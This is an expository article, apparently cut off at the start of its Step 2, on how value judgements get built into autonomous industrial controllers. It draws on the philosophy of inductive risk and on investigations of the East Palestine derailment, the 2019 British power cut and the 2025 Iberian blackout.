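# Ethical choices built into autonomous industrial systems: finding, recording and reviewing them

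## What a value judgement is in an autonomous control system

An autonomous industrial system is control equipment that selects and carries out actions in a plant, electricity grid, railway or machine without a person approving each one. It may hold a chemical reactor at its working temperature, disconnect part of a grid when supply runs short, or stop a train before it reaches a flooded stretch of track. Its engineers must choose many settings beforehand, such as the temperature at which the reactor shuts down and the order in which districts lose power. Many of these are purely technical, but others determine who bears a risk or how much safety a company will trade for output. A design decision that determines how to weigh or share harms and benefits is an embedded ethical choice, whether or not its makers saw it as ethical. *A Framework for Ethics in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Khargonekar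 and Sampath, 2020) draws on a warning by the political theorist Langdon Winner that designers can open some social options and close others without meaning to.

### The layers of industrial control

The smallest unit of control is the loop. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the reading with a target value called the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor adjusts the process accordingly. A household thermostat works this way. Industrial loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

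Engineers stack these loops in layers. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, describes three for a typical process plant. The regulatory layer at the bottom keeps temperatures, levels and pressures from drifting. The supervisory layer above it sends it setpoints and keeps the plant within its limits. At the top, a real-time optimiser recalculates the most profitable setpoints for the supervisory layer. Most plants don't have an automatic optimiser, so people work out the economics by hand or engineers build it into the supervisory layer. Each layer has to work several times more slowly than the one beneath it, or the two will interfere with each other.

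The optimiser works from an objective function, the formula whose value a controller tries to make as good as possible. Skogestad gives the usual form as a cost per second, which the optimiser tries to keep low:

$$J = p_F F - p_P P + p_Q Q$$

Here *F* is the flow of raw material, *P* the flow of product, *Q* the energy used, and each *p* is a price. The formula has no term for a worker's exposure to fumes or for smoke in nearby streets. They can enter only as limits on the optimiser or as prices that someone decides to add.

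The supervisory layer often has an objective function too. In model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the next stretch of operation and picks the best control moves, this function is typically a weighted sum of the squared deviations from each setpoint and the squared size of each control move. The weights set how much each aim counts against the others. If an engineer doubles the weight on product purity but not the weight on vessel pressure, the controller will let pressure stray further from its setpoint to keep purity closer to its own.

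Academic researchers often propose replacing the layers with a single large optimiser. Skogestad objects that such a design has no setpoints, and that engineers then struggle to put a money value on robustness, the margin that keeps a plant stable when the model is wrong. This also makes the design harder to review, because an outsider can ask why a setpoint is 180 degrees and not 190, but would find it much harder to question a margin that appears only as one price among many.

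Hazardous plants also have a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic and actuators. It moves the plant to a safe state, such as stopped, isolated or vented, when a reading crosses a trip threshold. Designers often keep it independent of the ordinary controls so that one failure cannot disable both, although some recent products combine them. According to NIST, its purpose is to bring the risk of a known event "within the organization's risk tolerance". Using the organisation's tolerance as the standard is a value judgement, since the people at risk may not belong to the organisation.

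Finally, the operator supervises the system while it runs, watching screens and adjusting setpoints. NIST regards human oversight as essential in most safety-critical operations, but notes that people cannot reliably meet some of the timing demands. Operators therefore oversee the general operation rather than approve each action, and they may not learn what trade-off a threshold involves until the system acts on it.

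### What a learned controller changes

In the layers above, an engineer writes the rule and enters the numbers. Some plants now run learned controllers, which get their rules from data. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a score called the reward. Training adjusts the program to raise that score. The reward is an objective function, so somebody still chose its weights. But the resulting rule is spread over many numerical parameters, and a reviewer may find no single number that sets the trip threshold or the order of priority.

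Tan and Hoffmann (2026), two researchers at the automation supplier ABB, write in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* that customers are used to equipment that runs deterministically, giving the same response to the same input, for five to ten years or longer. They expect customers to notice that AI's output varies, that its behaviour over its lifetime is uncertain, and that it leaves fewer decisions to human experts. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of American workshops, add that a learning system may learn unsafe behaviour, and that determinism helps investigators trace a failure to its cause. A trained network whose parameters no longer change can still be deterministic, but the plant no longer has a rule that its staff can read.

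### The argument from inductive risk

A value judgement is a choice that evidence alone cannot settle. Suppose a controller estimates a 10 per cent chance that a pump seal is about to fail. Better sensors might improve the estimate, but whether 10 per cent is enough to stop the pump depends on how bad a needless stoppage is, how bad a leak is, and who suffers from each. Evidence is still relevant to the choice, because learning that the fluid is toxic gives good reason to stop the pump at a lower estimated chance of failure.

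A test item in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a machine in detail, including its speed of 1,379 revolutions per minute and its 56 minutes of tool wear. It gives the price of insuring the machine against failure but omits the cost of an uninsured failure. The correct answer is to report the probability of failure, flag the missing cost and make no decision, because without that cost there is no threshold for how probable failure must be to justify insurance.

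The philosophical argument behind this goes back to Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He was writing about scientists who accept or reject hypotheses. Restated for a controller, his argument runs as follows:

1. The evidence that a danger is present, or absent, never amounts to certainty.
2. Acting on uncertain evidence therefore takes a standard of proof, a point at which the evidence counts as strong enough.
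3. The right standard depends on how bad each possible error would be.
4. How bad an error would be is at least partly an ethical matter.

Whoever sets the standard of evidence therefore makes a value judgement. In Rudner's examples from industrial quality control, we want far more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

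The second premise still applies when a designer takes the standard from convention. Somebody once chose that standard for some purpose, and a designer who adopts it accepts its balance of errors for a new purpose. An engineer might see no ethical choice in using a 5 per cent significance level, for instance, because statisticians commonly use it. But Rudner cites a statistics textbook of the time, according to which the common levels became established without any firm theoretical justification.

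The fourth premise is weakest where one party bears the consequences of both errors. If a false alarm and a missed fault each cost the same factory some money and hurt nobody, the threshold is a commercial matter. It becomes an ethical matter when the errors affect different people, for example when a false alarm stops the company's production for an hour and a missed leak injures its neighbours.

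Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, revived and extended the argument. "Inductive risk" is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas points out that, for any given test, one can reduce false positives (alarms with no danger) only by accepting more false negatives (dangers with no alarm), and the reverse. Only a better test reduces both, and better tests cost money. A two-year cancer study on 200 rats, for example, cost roughly 3 million dollars. Institutions weigh the two errors differently. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a partial history of cold fusion, quotes a later passage by Douglas on emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and on courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

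The extension matters more for learned systems. Douglas argues that values enter well before the final verdict, when researchers choose a method, sort their data and interpret it. One example is a set of rat liver slides from a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. Pathologists evaluated the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and reported different numbers of tumours each time. For the 1990 evaluation, a contractor assembled seven experts at the paper industry's request. They could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its regulation as a result. Pathologists will underestimate the danger if they call every borderline growth harmless, and overestimate it if they call them all cancerous.

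People who label training data for a fault detector also make value judgements. A technician who marks doubtful vibration records as "normal" makes the detector slower to raise an alarm, and a reviewer who checks only the threshold setting won't see this. Evaluating the finished model involves the same kind of risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this idea to a contest in predicting how people's lives turn out. Wrongly concluding that lives are hard to predict could deprive society of some effective policies, while the opposite mistake could harm the people those policies should help and misdirect public money.

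### Jeffrey's reply, and why it does not help a controller

The best-known answer to this argument is that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, held that their proper task is to state how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis is the same whether the batch is for children or for pet monkeys, but a doctor and a vet may reasonably demand different levels of confidence in it. A scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all will fail one of them, but both can use a stated probability to make their own decision.

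Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists only report probabilities. He argued that reporting that the probability is *p* means accepting the hypothesis that it is *p*, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it. The dispute about science has continued since then. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that the original argument was flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

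Controllers can be discussed without resolving any of this. A controller is in the position of the doctor in the example rather than the scientist, because at every cycle it either closes the valve or leaves it open, and leaving it open also has consequences. In Jeffrey's paper, a person unsure of the ice on a lake can place a large or a small bet on it, but a skater cannot choose to fall in only part way. Suppose the skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the sum is 4 − 1 = 3, which favours skating. If the soaking is five times as bad as the skating is good, the same belief about the ice gives 4 − 5 = −1, and the skater should stay ashore. Jeffrey granted that in industrial quality control, where the cases are closest to a controller's, the context usually makes clear which action is being considered.

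His division of labour is still good engineering practice. A designer can build one module that estimates the probability of a fault and another that compares the estimate with a threshold. The most visible value judgement, the choice of threshold, is then in one place, and somebody can be made responsible for it. The separation is imperfect because, as the liver slides show, the estimate also depends on how people labelled the doubtful cases.

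Always choosing the most cautious setting still involves a value judgement. Jeffrey considers a rule of this type, minimax, which picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. He thinks it is sensible in some conditions but excessive as a general policy. A safety system that trips at the faintest sign of trouble also causes harm, to the passengers in the stopped train or the patients in a hospital without mains power.

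### Faults, disliked choices, unnoticed choices and real disagreement

People who object to an autonomous system's action may be objecting to quite different things. For example, a railway controller might stop trains when it estimates that the chance of flooding ahead is above 5 per cent.

If a corroded sensor reads "dry" and a train runs into water, the fault is technical. The system failed to meet its specification and needs repair. No one has to debate values to diagnose the fault, although the earlier decision about how many spare sensors to buy was a value judgement.

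Suppose the sensors work, the railway's managers chose 5 per cent openly and within the law, and a commuter who is often late thinks the figure absurd. The commuter may be right, but this is still a lawful choice that someone dislikes. The managers are responsible for it and had a reason for it, and the commuter has someone to complain to.

It is different if the 5 per cent was a default in the supplier's software. The controller meets its specification and breaks no rule, but nobody at the railway compared the harm of a flooded train with the harm of one stranded in a tunnel, or knew there was a choice to make. Rudner raised the same worry about the first atomic test. He wanted to know how probable the scientists had required it to be that the chain reaction would stay under control, and whether they had considered the question in that form at all. Tan and Hoffmann suggest why companies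 miss such choices. Companies tend to see ethics as an obstacle to business goals, may not realise that it covers their technical work, and leave it to separate legal or integrity departments.

Reasonable people still disagree about some choices when they have all the facts. One engineer may give most weight to preventing a rare drowning, while another gives more to the one or two frail passengers who fall ill each time a train stands for hours. More data will not settle the disagreement, so someone with the authority has to make the choice. Once someone points out an unnoticed default, it often turns out to involve a disagreement of this kind.

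### Hard ethics, soft ethics and ethical uncertainty

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics shows where such disagreements can legitimately arise. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) applies it to software that adjusts its own behaviour. Hard ethics covers the limits that law, regulation and safety requirements place on what the system may do. Soft ethics covers the choices left open within those limits, where several courses may be defensible. For a drone that monitors the environment, the paper's example, aviation rules are hard constraints, but how far to disturb wildlife for better data, or to photograph near houses, is a soft question.

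Ethical uncertainty means not knowing which weighing of values is right or expected, even when the technical facts are known. Autili and colleagues name three sources of it, and each has a counterpart in a grid controller that must cut supply to some districts:

- Designers have only a limited view of what the people affected expect. They may never have asked residents which cuts they would find tolerable.
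- Those expectations depend on context. An hour without power in mild weather is a nuisance, and in a hard frost it can be dangerous.
- Expectations are plural and open to interpretation. "Share the cuts fairly" could mean equal hours for every district, or protection for the districts with the most sick and elderly people.

Engineers are used to uncertain requirements, usually because a specification is incomplete or still changing. Autili and colleagues argue that ethical uncertainty is different because a requirement can be explicit and still have more than one possible interpretation. They propose that systems settle some ethical preferences while running.

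### ALARP and the safety case

The law sometimes sets the edge of the envelope by a balancing test instead of a fixed limit. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires companies to reduce risks to employees and others "so far as reasonably practicable". Specialists call the resulting test ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the meaning from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board, which described weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The dutyholder, the company legally responsible for the installation, must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

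ALARP is therefore hard ethics in that nobody may opt out of it, but applying it requires a value judgement about when a disproportion counts as gross. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what the test means.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Judging what is acceptably safe again requires a standard of proof, and the setting matters as much. Topcu and colleagues hold that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the surroundings, the assumptions in the reasoning and the faults its writers considered. If engineers justified a flood threshold for an open line, a railway needs a new argument before using it in a tunnel. If a controller keeps learning after the regulator accepts it, the safety case may no longer describe the system in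 service.

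## How hidden choices have surfaced in operation

A safety case covers the conditions its writers thought of, and some ethical choices built into a system have no visible effect until other conditions arise. Investigators have examined three examples in detail: a freight train derailment in Ohio in 2023, a power cut in Britain in 2019, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal in 2025. The automatic equipment in all three followed fixed logic and did not learn, which is partly why investigators could trace so much of the harm to particular settings.

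### The hot bearing at East Palestine

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train overheated and failed in East Palestine, Ohio. Thirty-eight cars derailed, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials, and a fire broke out. Nobody died, but emergency crews evacuated about 2,000 residents. Three days later, contractors who feared an explosion released and burned the vinyl chloride in five tank cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) that releasing and burning the chemical was unnecessary, a finding the railway disputes.

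The railway had sensors for exactly this danger. Hot bearing detectors beside the track measure each bearing as a train passes and compare its temperature with that of the air. The NTSB's preliminary report of February 2023 gives the readings from the last three detectors the train passed:

| Detector | Distance from the one before | Bearing's temperature above the air | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
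| Sebring | | 38°F | No alert |
| Salem | About 11 miles | 103°F | Low-priority alert to an analyst |
| East Palestine | About 19 miles | 253°F | Alarm to the crew |

Norfolk Southern set its own alarm levels. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary* (2024) describes an "absolute alert" for a bearing more than 200°F hotter than the air, and a "non-critical alert" for any of three lesser signs:

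- The bearing is between 170°F and 200°F hotter than the air.
- It is 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of the same axle.
- Its temperature is climbing from one detector to the next, or jumps between two of them.

The Salem reading of 103°F was well below both fixed levels. It triggered a low-priority alert, which went to an analyst in Atlanta and not to the crew. PBS reported that the analyst was working alone from home, monitoring alerts from every detector on the railway's network, and did not see this one. Seeing it would have made no difference, because the railway's rules required no action on a single elevated reading. The crew got its first warning at East Palestine and began to brake, but by then the axle was about to fail.

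These levels trade needless stops against missed failures. The Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, points out that a sound bearing can read hot on a sunny day, so a low level would stop many healthy trains. Those stops delay the railway and its customers. A missed failure is also expensive for the railway. Norfolk Southern later agreed to settlements of $310 million with the federal government and $600 million with people who had sued. It therefore had a financial reason to avoid derailments, but the residents who had to leave their homes had no part in choosing the levels.

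Besides the threshold, NTSB investigators blamed the distance between detectors and the difficulty of measuring a bearing's internal temperature from the trackside. If the sensor reads low, a threshold that looks cautious lets through bearings hotter than its designers intended.

### The dispute over federal thresholds

American railways had installed and run these detectors voluntarily for decades. The NTSB called on the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, to set minimum requirements for them, including criteria for alert and alarm thresholds and a maximum distance between detectors. It also asked for rules on how railways respond to an alert and how they install, inspect and maintain the equipment.

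The Reason Foundation's *Takeaways from the NTSB’s final report on the East Palestine derailment*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, objects that the NTSB did not have the evidence to conclude that regulation would improve safety. It points to the NTSB's own finding that research is still needed to learn whether lower thresholds "would produce a significant safety improvement", and calls it a basic logical error to admit this and still draw that conclusion.

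The objection is weaker than it first appears when applied to the thresholds. In its recommendations on thresholds and on responses to alerts, the NTSB first tells the FRA to use the results of the research, and the Reason Foundation acknowledges that the NTSB expects research to come before regulation. Only the recommendation on installation, inspection and maintenance does not depend on that research, and it is mostly about keeping detectors reliable. One can reasonably think detectors should work properly even before anyone knows the best thresholds.

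The objection applies more strongly to the Railway Safety Act of 2023. This bill would have required a detector every 10, 15 or 20 miles, depending partly on population density, before anyone had done the research. The gap of about 19 miles between the detectors at Salem and East Palestine would have met the 20-mile limit.

How many needless stops to accept to prevent one derailment near a town would still be a value judgement after the research is done. A federal minimum would move part of that judgement from the railways to a public body, which is a reason to involve a regulator even if the research finds that the railways' present levels are about right.

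### What the regulator and the railways have done since

The Federal Railroad Administration has responded with non-binding advice. Its *Second Supplement to Safety Advisory 2023–01* (2024) repeats earlier recommendations on hot bearing detectors, with more emphasis on analysing trends, combining data from different kinds of detector, and having a proper process for dealing with what the detectors show.

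The railways changed some of their own rules. According to the AAR, from July 2025 a detector reading of 170°F, rather than 200°F, is enough to take a car out of service if the bearing is confirmed to be hotter than others. The six largest freight railways also adopted a common algorithm for spotting bearings that are warming up, to use alongside their own algorithms, and agreed to share its alerts. Norfolk Southern put a second person on the monitoring desk and told investigators it was trying to add a third.

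The lower threshold would not have caught the bearing at Salem. The bearing was 103°F above the air temperature on a winter evening, which is well below 170°F whether measured as an absolute temperature or relative to the air. Under the industry's rule, a bearing also counts as overheated when it is 95°F hotter than its mate, but the Salem bearing would have met that test only if its mate had been within 8°F of the air temperature. The common trend algorithm therefore seems more relevant. Whether it would have stopped this train depends on how steep a rise triggers an alert and what a railway must do in response.

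Congress has not made any of this compulsory. A new bill, the Railway Safety Act of 2026, is pending. In July 2026, Senator Shelley Moore Capito was leaning against attaching a rail safety measure to an extension of highway funding (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*). The November elections improved the bill's prospects. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is preparing to lead the Senate Commerce Committee again, called it "absolutely" a priority (Datoc and Sivak, 2026, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*).

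### How relays chose the districts in the British power cut

The equipment that cut electricity to parts of England and Wales on 9 August 2019 acted without human approval, unlike Norfolk Southern's detectors, which could at most advise a crew to stop.

The British grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. If generators supply less power than customers are using, the frequency falls, and a large enough fall can collapse the whole system. Just before five that afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line. The energy regulator Ofgem found that two large power stations, the Hornsea One wind farm and the gas plant at Little Barford, then disconnected, as did smaller local generators. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems puts the total loss at 1,691 megawatts (MW).

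The grid's fast reserve was smaller than the combined loss because of an earlier choice. Bialek (2019), in slides on the event, explains that British rules required enough reserve to cover the loss of the largest single source of power, with no extra margin. That day the largest source was a 1,000 MW interconnector (a cable link to another grid), so the combined loss exceeded the requirement by 691 MW. Reserve costs money even when unused. The rule keeps that cost down for everyone, but when two large losses coincide, the people the automatic scheme disconnects bear the harm.

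That scheme is called Low Frequency Demand Disconnection, and it works in four steps:

1. The regional companies that run the local networks decide in advance which circuits to cut at each stage.
2. A relay, a device that operates a switch when a measurement crosses a set level, monitors the frequency at a substation.
3. When the frequency reaches the level for that relay's stage, the relay opens the switch and everyone on the circuit loses power.
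4. If the frequency keeps falling, relays set to lower levels cut off further circuits.

The first stage acted at 48.8 Hz and cut about 5 per cent of demand, and the frequency recovered. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, the official final report, counts over a million affected customers. A relay of this kind measures only frequency. It cannot distinguish a street of empty offices from one with a patient on a home ventilator, so any protection for the patient has to come from the company's choice of circuits or from a backup supply. Unless the company changes its list, the districts in the first stage will also lose power first next time.

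Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), attributes a loss of power on the Wirral line, near Liverpool, to the scheme in its *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020). It says the scheme may also have cut eight rural signalling supplies. ORR holds that a dutyholder must arrange its own backup wherever a loss of power could cause an emergency. It told Network Rail, which owns the tracks, to work out with the regional companies how the scheme affects the railway.

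### The trains that needed a technician

The longest railway delays had a different cause. Most electric trains kept running through the dip in frequency, but 29 trains of two related types, Class 700 and Class 717, shut down within a fifth of a second of the frequency reaching 49 Hz. The frequency stayed below 49 Hz for about 33 seconds and was back to normal in under four minutes. Drivers restarted 7 of the trains. The other 22 could not move until a technician arrived with a laptop, and at first there were too few technicians. Across the network, operators cancelled 371 trains and cut short or altered another 220.

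Siemens, which built the trains, had chosen the 49 Hz cut-off. The relevant standard allows the supply to fall to 47 Hz, but according to its note for designers, trains need to operate normally only between 49 and 51 Hz and may disconnect their drives outside that range. Siemens followed the note. The ORR found no breach of the regulations that would justify enforcement.

A later decision about how to restart the trains stranded the passengers. Under the older software, version 3.25, a driver could clear a lock-out by resetting the train's battery. Siemens saw a danger that a driver who wanted to get moving might clear a lock-out without knowing its cause, send power back into damaged equipment, and start a fire or electrocute someone. In version 3.27 Siemens therefore made certain lock-outs last until a technician had examined the train, and it added low supply frequency to the conditions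 that trigger such a lock-out.

Low frequency did not belong on that list. According to the ORR, the train disconnects at low frequency because its power converter might otherwise interfere with the signals. That risk ends when the frequency recovers, so the train could safely restart by itself. Siemens told the ORR that in the original design the train did so once the frequency rose above 49.5 Hz.

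The ORR concluded that the disruption appeared "not to have been given weight" when Siemens set the protection. It also identified a more general mistake. Most faults that need a technician occur on one train at a time, but a dip in the grid's frequency affects every train at once, and all those with the same software respond in the same way. A permanent lock-out that makes sense for one train with a burnt cable can therefore immobilise a fleet. The ORR describes this collective response as in line with the software's design but "not an explicit intention".

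Siemens's newer train software locked trains out permanently after a temporary drop in the frequency of the power supply. This choice came to light because Siemens was still installing the new version. Trains of the same types, some with the older software and some with the newer, met the same drop on the same afternoon, and only those with the newer version needed a technician. Siemens accepted that a temporary drop should not cause a permanent lock-out and agreed to patch all the trains. The rail regulator, the ORR, also told it to check every other condition that triggered a permanent lock-out.

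### Protection that spread the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by engineers from two unaffected grids. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the panel's final report, published in March 2026. It describes the blackout as the most severe on the European grid in over 20 years and the first driven by rising voltage.

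Generators have protection that disconnects them when the voltage gets high enough to destroy their electronics and insulation. The owner or manufacturer sets the voltage that triggers this, within limits set by grid rules. For a single plant, disconnecting looks like the easy choice because it costs the owner a few hours of sales, while staying connected may wreck expensive equipment.

When a plant disconnects, the voltage on the grid can rise. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. A long line carrying little current supplies more reactive power than it absorbs. If a plant that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises, and the lines that carried the plant's output now carry less current,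 which raises the voltage further. The higher voltage may then trigger the protection at nearby plants and disconnect them too.

Slides that ENTSO-E (2026) prepared for the press put the start of the blackout's final sequence at 12:32:57, when 355 MW was lost in Granada. That was about 1.4 per cent of the demand Spain went on to lose, which the trade publication Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW. Modern Power Systems reports that about twenty seconds later, wind and solar plants in five other provinces disconnected, removing at least 930 MW. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Operators had no time to deliberate, so the protection settings, together with the state of the grid that morning, largely determined the outcome.

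Spain and Portugal, like Britain, had automatic schemes that cut off customers. The schemes operated but could not stop the collapse, because their designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, not for this kind of emergency. Cutting demand helps in a shortage, but it also leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage.

Protection settings were only part of the cause. The panel, which described a "perfect storm of multiple factors" (quoted in Maturana and Blackburn, 2026), also lists grid oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and differences in how operators regulate voltage. With better voltage control, the same settings might have caused no harm that day.

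### Whether plants disconnected too early

The evidence on whether plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed is mixed. A Spanish government inquiry concluded in June 2025 that some plants had apparently disconnected improperly. The panel's factual report that October attributed some of the trips just before the collapse to overvoltage protection, but the cause of most of them was still unknown. The panel examined how generators' protection settings had performed for its final report, and Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* lists those settings among the root causes. ENTSO-E's summary names generator disconnections as a cause but doesn't call them breaches.

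A plant can also disconnect at what looks like the wrong moment without breaking any rule. *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, an article that the World Game Workshop reposted, describes data from the makers of small solar installations. Many of their inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, tripped on high voltage on the day of the blackout. According to the final report, such installations are sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission grid is within acceptable limits. An inverter on a roof measures the voltage at the house, which may be higher than the voltage the grid operator is watching. If many inverters with similar settings trip together, the effect can be like a large power station switching off, and the operator may have no direct view of them.

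This makes responsibility hard to assign. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, denied wrongdoing, and that ENTSO-E's president attributed the problem to voltage control, not renewable energy. An owner who sets a cautious trip level protects a real asset, and might reasonably say that controlling the grid's voltage is someone else's job.

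The panel recommended better monitoring, closer coordination and more data sharing between the companies involved, along with changes to regulation. It considers all of this possible with existing technology. Spain's energy regulator had already approved a rule in June 2025 that lets wind and solar plants help to control voltage.

### What carries over to learned controllers

The three cases show problems that machine learning would not remove. Because none of the equipment used machine learning, the cases cannot be used to estimate how often or how badly a learned controller would fail.

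According to the AAR, American railways are now installing trackside portals that photograph passing cars, use artificial intelligence to look for defects, and send suspicious images to experts. A learned detector like this still needs a threshold, so somebody has to decide how suspicious an image must be before an expert sees it.

Trained networks also have the problem of identical responses, and may make it worse. A supplier that installs one trained network on every train in a fleet gives them all the same reaction to a rare event, as Siemens did with version 3.27. Engineers have to simulate the fleet and the grid that feeds it to find out what happens when all the trains stop together, because testing one train will not show this.

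A similar fault in a trained network would be harder to investigate. The ORR could compare two software versions, name the condition that caused the lock-out, and ask for a patch that removed it. A trained network may have no such condition. Engineers can replay the recorded inputs and see whether the network stops the train again, but retraining it to behave differently at 48.8 Hz may change its behaviour in other situations, so they would need to repeat much of the testing.

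Rare conditions also pose a different problem for learned systems than for fixed rules. Anyone who had read the Siemens specification could have predicted what the trains would do at 48.8 Hz. A learned controller's training data might have included few such dips in frequency, or none, and its designers might not know how it would respond until they tested it. But a learned detector could have recognized the rise from 38°F to 103°F as a warning sign by considering it together with the weather and the load. It would need records of many failing bearings to learn from, and a fixed rule about rising temperatures can catch some of the same failures while remaining readable.

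### What the cases share and where they differ

In all three cases, much of the equipment worked as configured, but its settings made most sense for one piece of equipment alone, and the harm depended on what surrounded it. The failed bearing at East Palestine was on a hopper car, but the danger to the town came from the tank cars in the same train. The lock-out was reasonable for one damaged train, and the overvoltage trip for one solar plant, but they caused harm when many trains or plants acted at once. A review that checked each device against its own specification would probably have passed most of them.

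These cases differ in how deliberate the choice was. The British disconnection scheme is openly a decision about who loses power first. Norfolk Southern's alarm levels were also deliberate, and the industry openly discusses the false alarms it wants to avoid, but the people living beside the track had no say. Nobody seems to have noticed that the permanent lock-out for low frequency was a choice. In Spain, no single person chose the combined effect, which came from the settings of many separate owners and manufacturers. The problem on the Iberian grid therefore can't be corrected with one patch, as Siemens's mistake could.

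A setting can cause harm without being unethical. The British relays cut off about 5 per cent of demand, which probably saved the supply to the rest. The Salem alert shows that the railway's rules missed one failing bearing, but any rule that lets trains run will miss some. The lock-out is the most clearly open to criticism because Siemens, despite having a good safety reason for the general rule, apparently gave no weight to the risk of stranding a fleet. This criticism would be just as fair if the frequency had never dropped.

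## Finding the value judgements in a design

A reviewer could have found the lock-out in Siemens's trains before the grid's frequency dropped, by listing every condition that disabled a train until a technician came and asking what would happen if a whole fleet met one of them at once. Engineers have long had methods for finding safety hazards this way. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that no method for finding ethical hazards has a comparable record, and that no law requires companies to show they have dealt with such hazards. When people look for ethical hazards at all, what they find depends mostly on who is looking.

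Four steps make the search more systematic. No standard prescribes them, but they work for fixed logic as well as for learned controllers:

1. Go through the places in the design where such choices usually sit.
2. Change each setting in simulation and note who gains and who loses.
3. Sort the choices into those that the law settles, those that company policy settles, and those that nobody has settled.
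4. Name whoever made each choice.

### Step 1: where to look

Most of the choices sit in nine places:

- The weights in the objective function. The reviewer needs every term and its weight, and should then ask which harms have no term at all.
- Limits that the controller may breach at a price. If the objective function only subtracts a penalty for exceeding a limit, the controller will exceed it whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than the penalty.
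- Trip thresholds, and who bears the false alarms and the missed dangers.
- The safe state. Shutting down a lathe protects everyone near it, but shutting down the fans in a road tunnel may not.
- The order in which the system serves people or areas, or cuts them off.
- The time horizon, meaning how far ahead the controller looks and how heavily it discounts later effects.
- The harm model, meaning which harms the system counts and how it adds them up.
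- The training data or simulator. A learned controller cannot respond sensibly to a harm that never appeared in either.
- The right to override, meaning who may stop the system, how quickly, and whether they need permission.

The time horizon is easy to miss. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of test simulations for learned process control, gives the usual form of the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to raise, an expected sum of discounted future rewards:

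$$Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward now, $r_1$ the reward one step later, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a controller acts once a minute and its engineers set $\gamma$ to 0.99. A harm one hour away then counts for about 55 per cent of the same harm now, and a harm one day away for less than a millionth. Corrosion that takes months to weaken a pipe would have almost no influence on training, even if the objective function gave it a heavy weight. Engineers often pick $\gamma$ to make training stable, and may never consider that it also reduces the weight given to future injuries.

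Reviewers can also use the harm model to question what designers left out. Trentesaux and Caillaud (2020), in *Ethical stakes of Industry 4.0*, imagine a fire in a factory whose control system can locate some of the workers. A conventional system would only sound the alarm. A more capable one could compare escape routes and direct people along those with the fewest expected casualties, but it might have to assign a value to each injury or worker. They ask whether it would be ethical just to sound the alarm when the system could do more. A reviewer should therefore also list the functions that the designers considered and rejected.

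### Step 2: changing the settings in simulation

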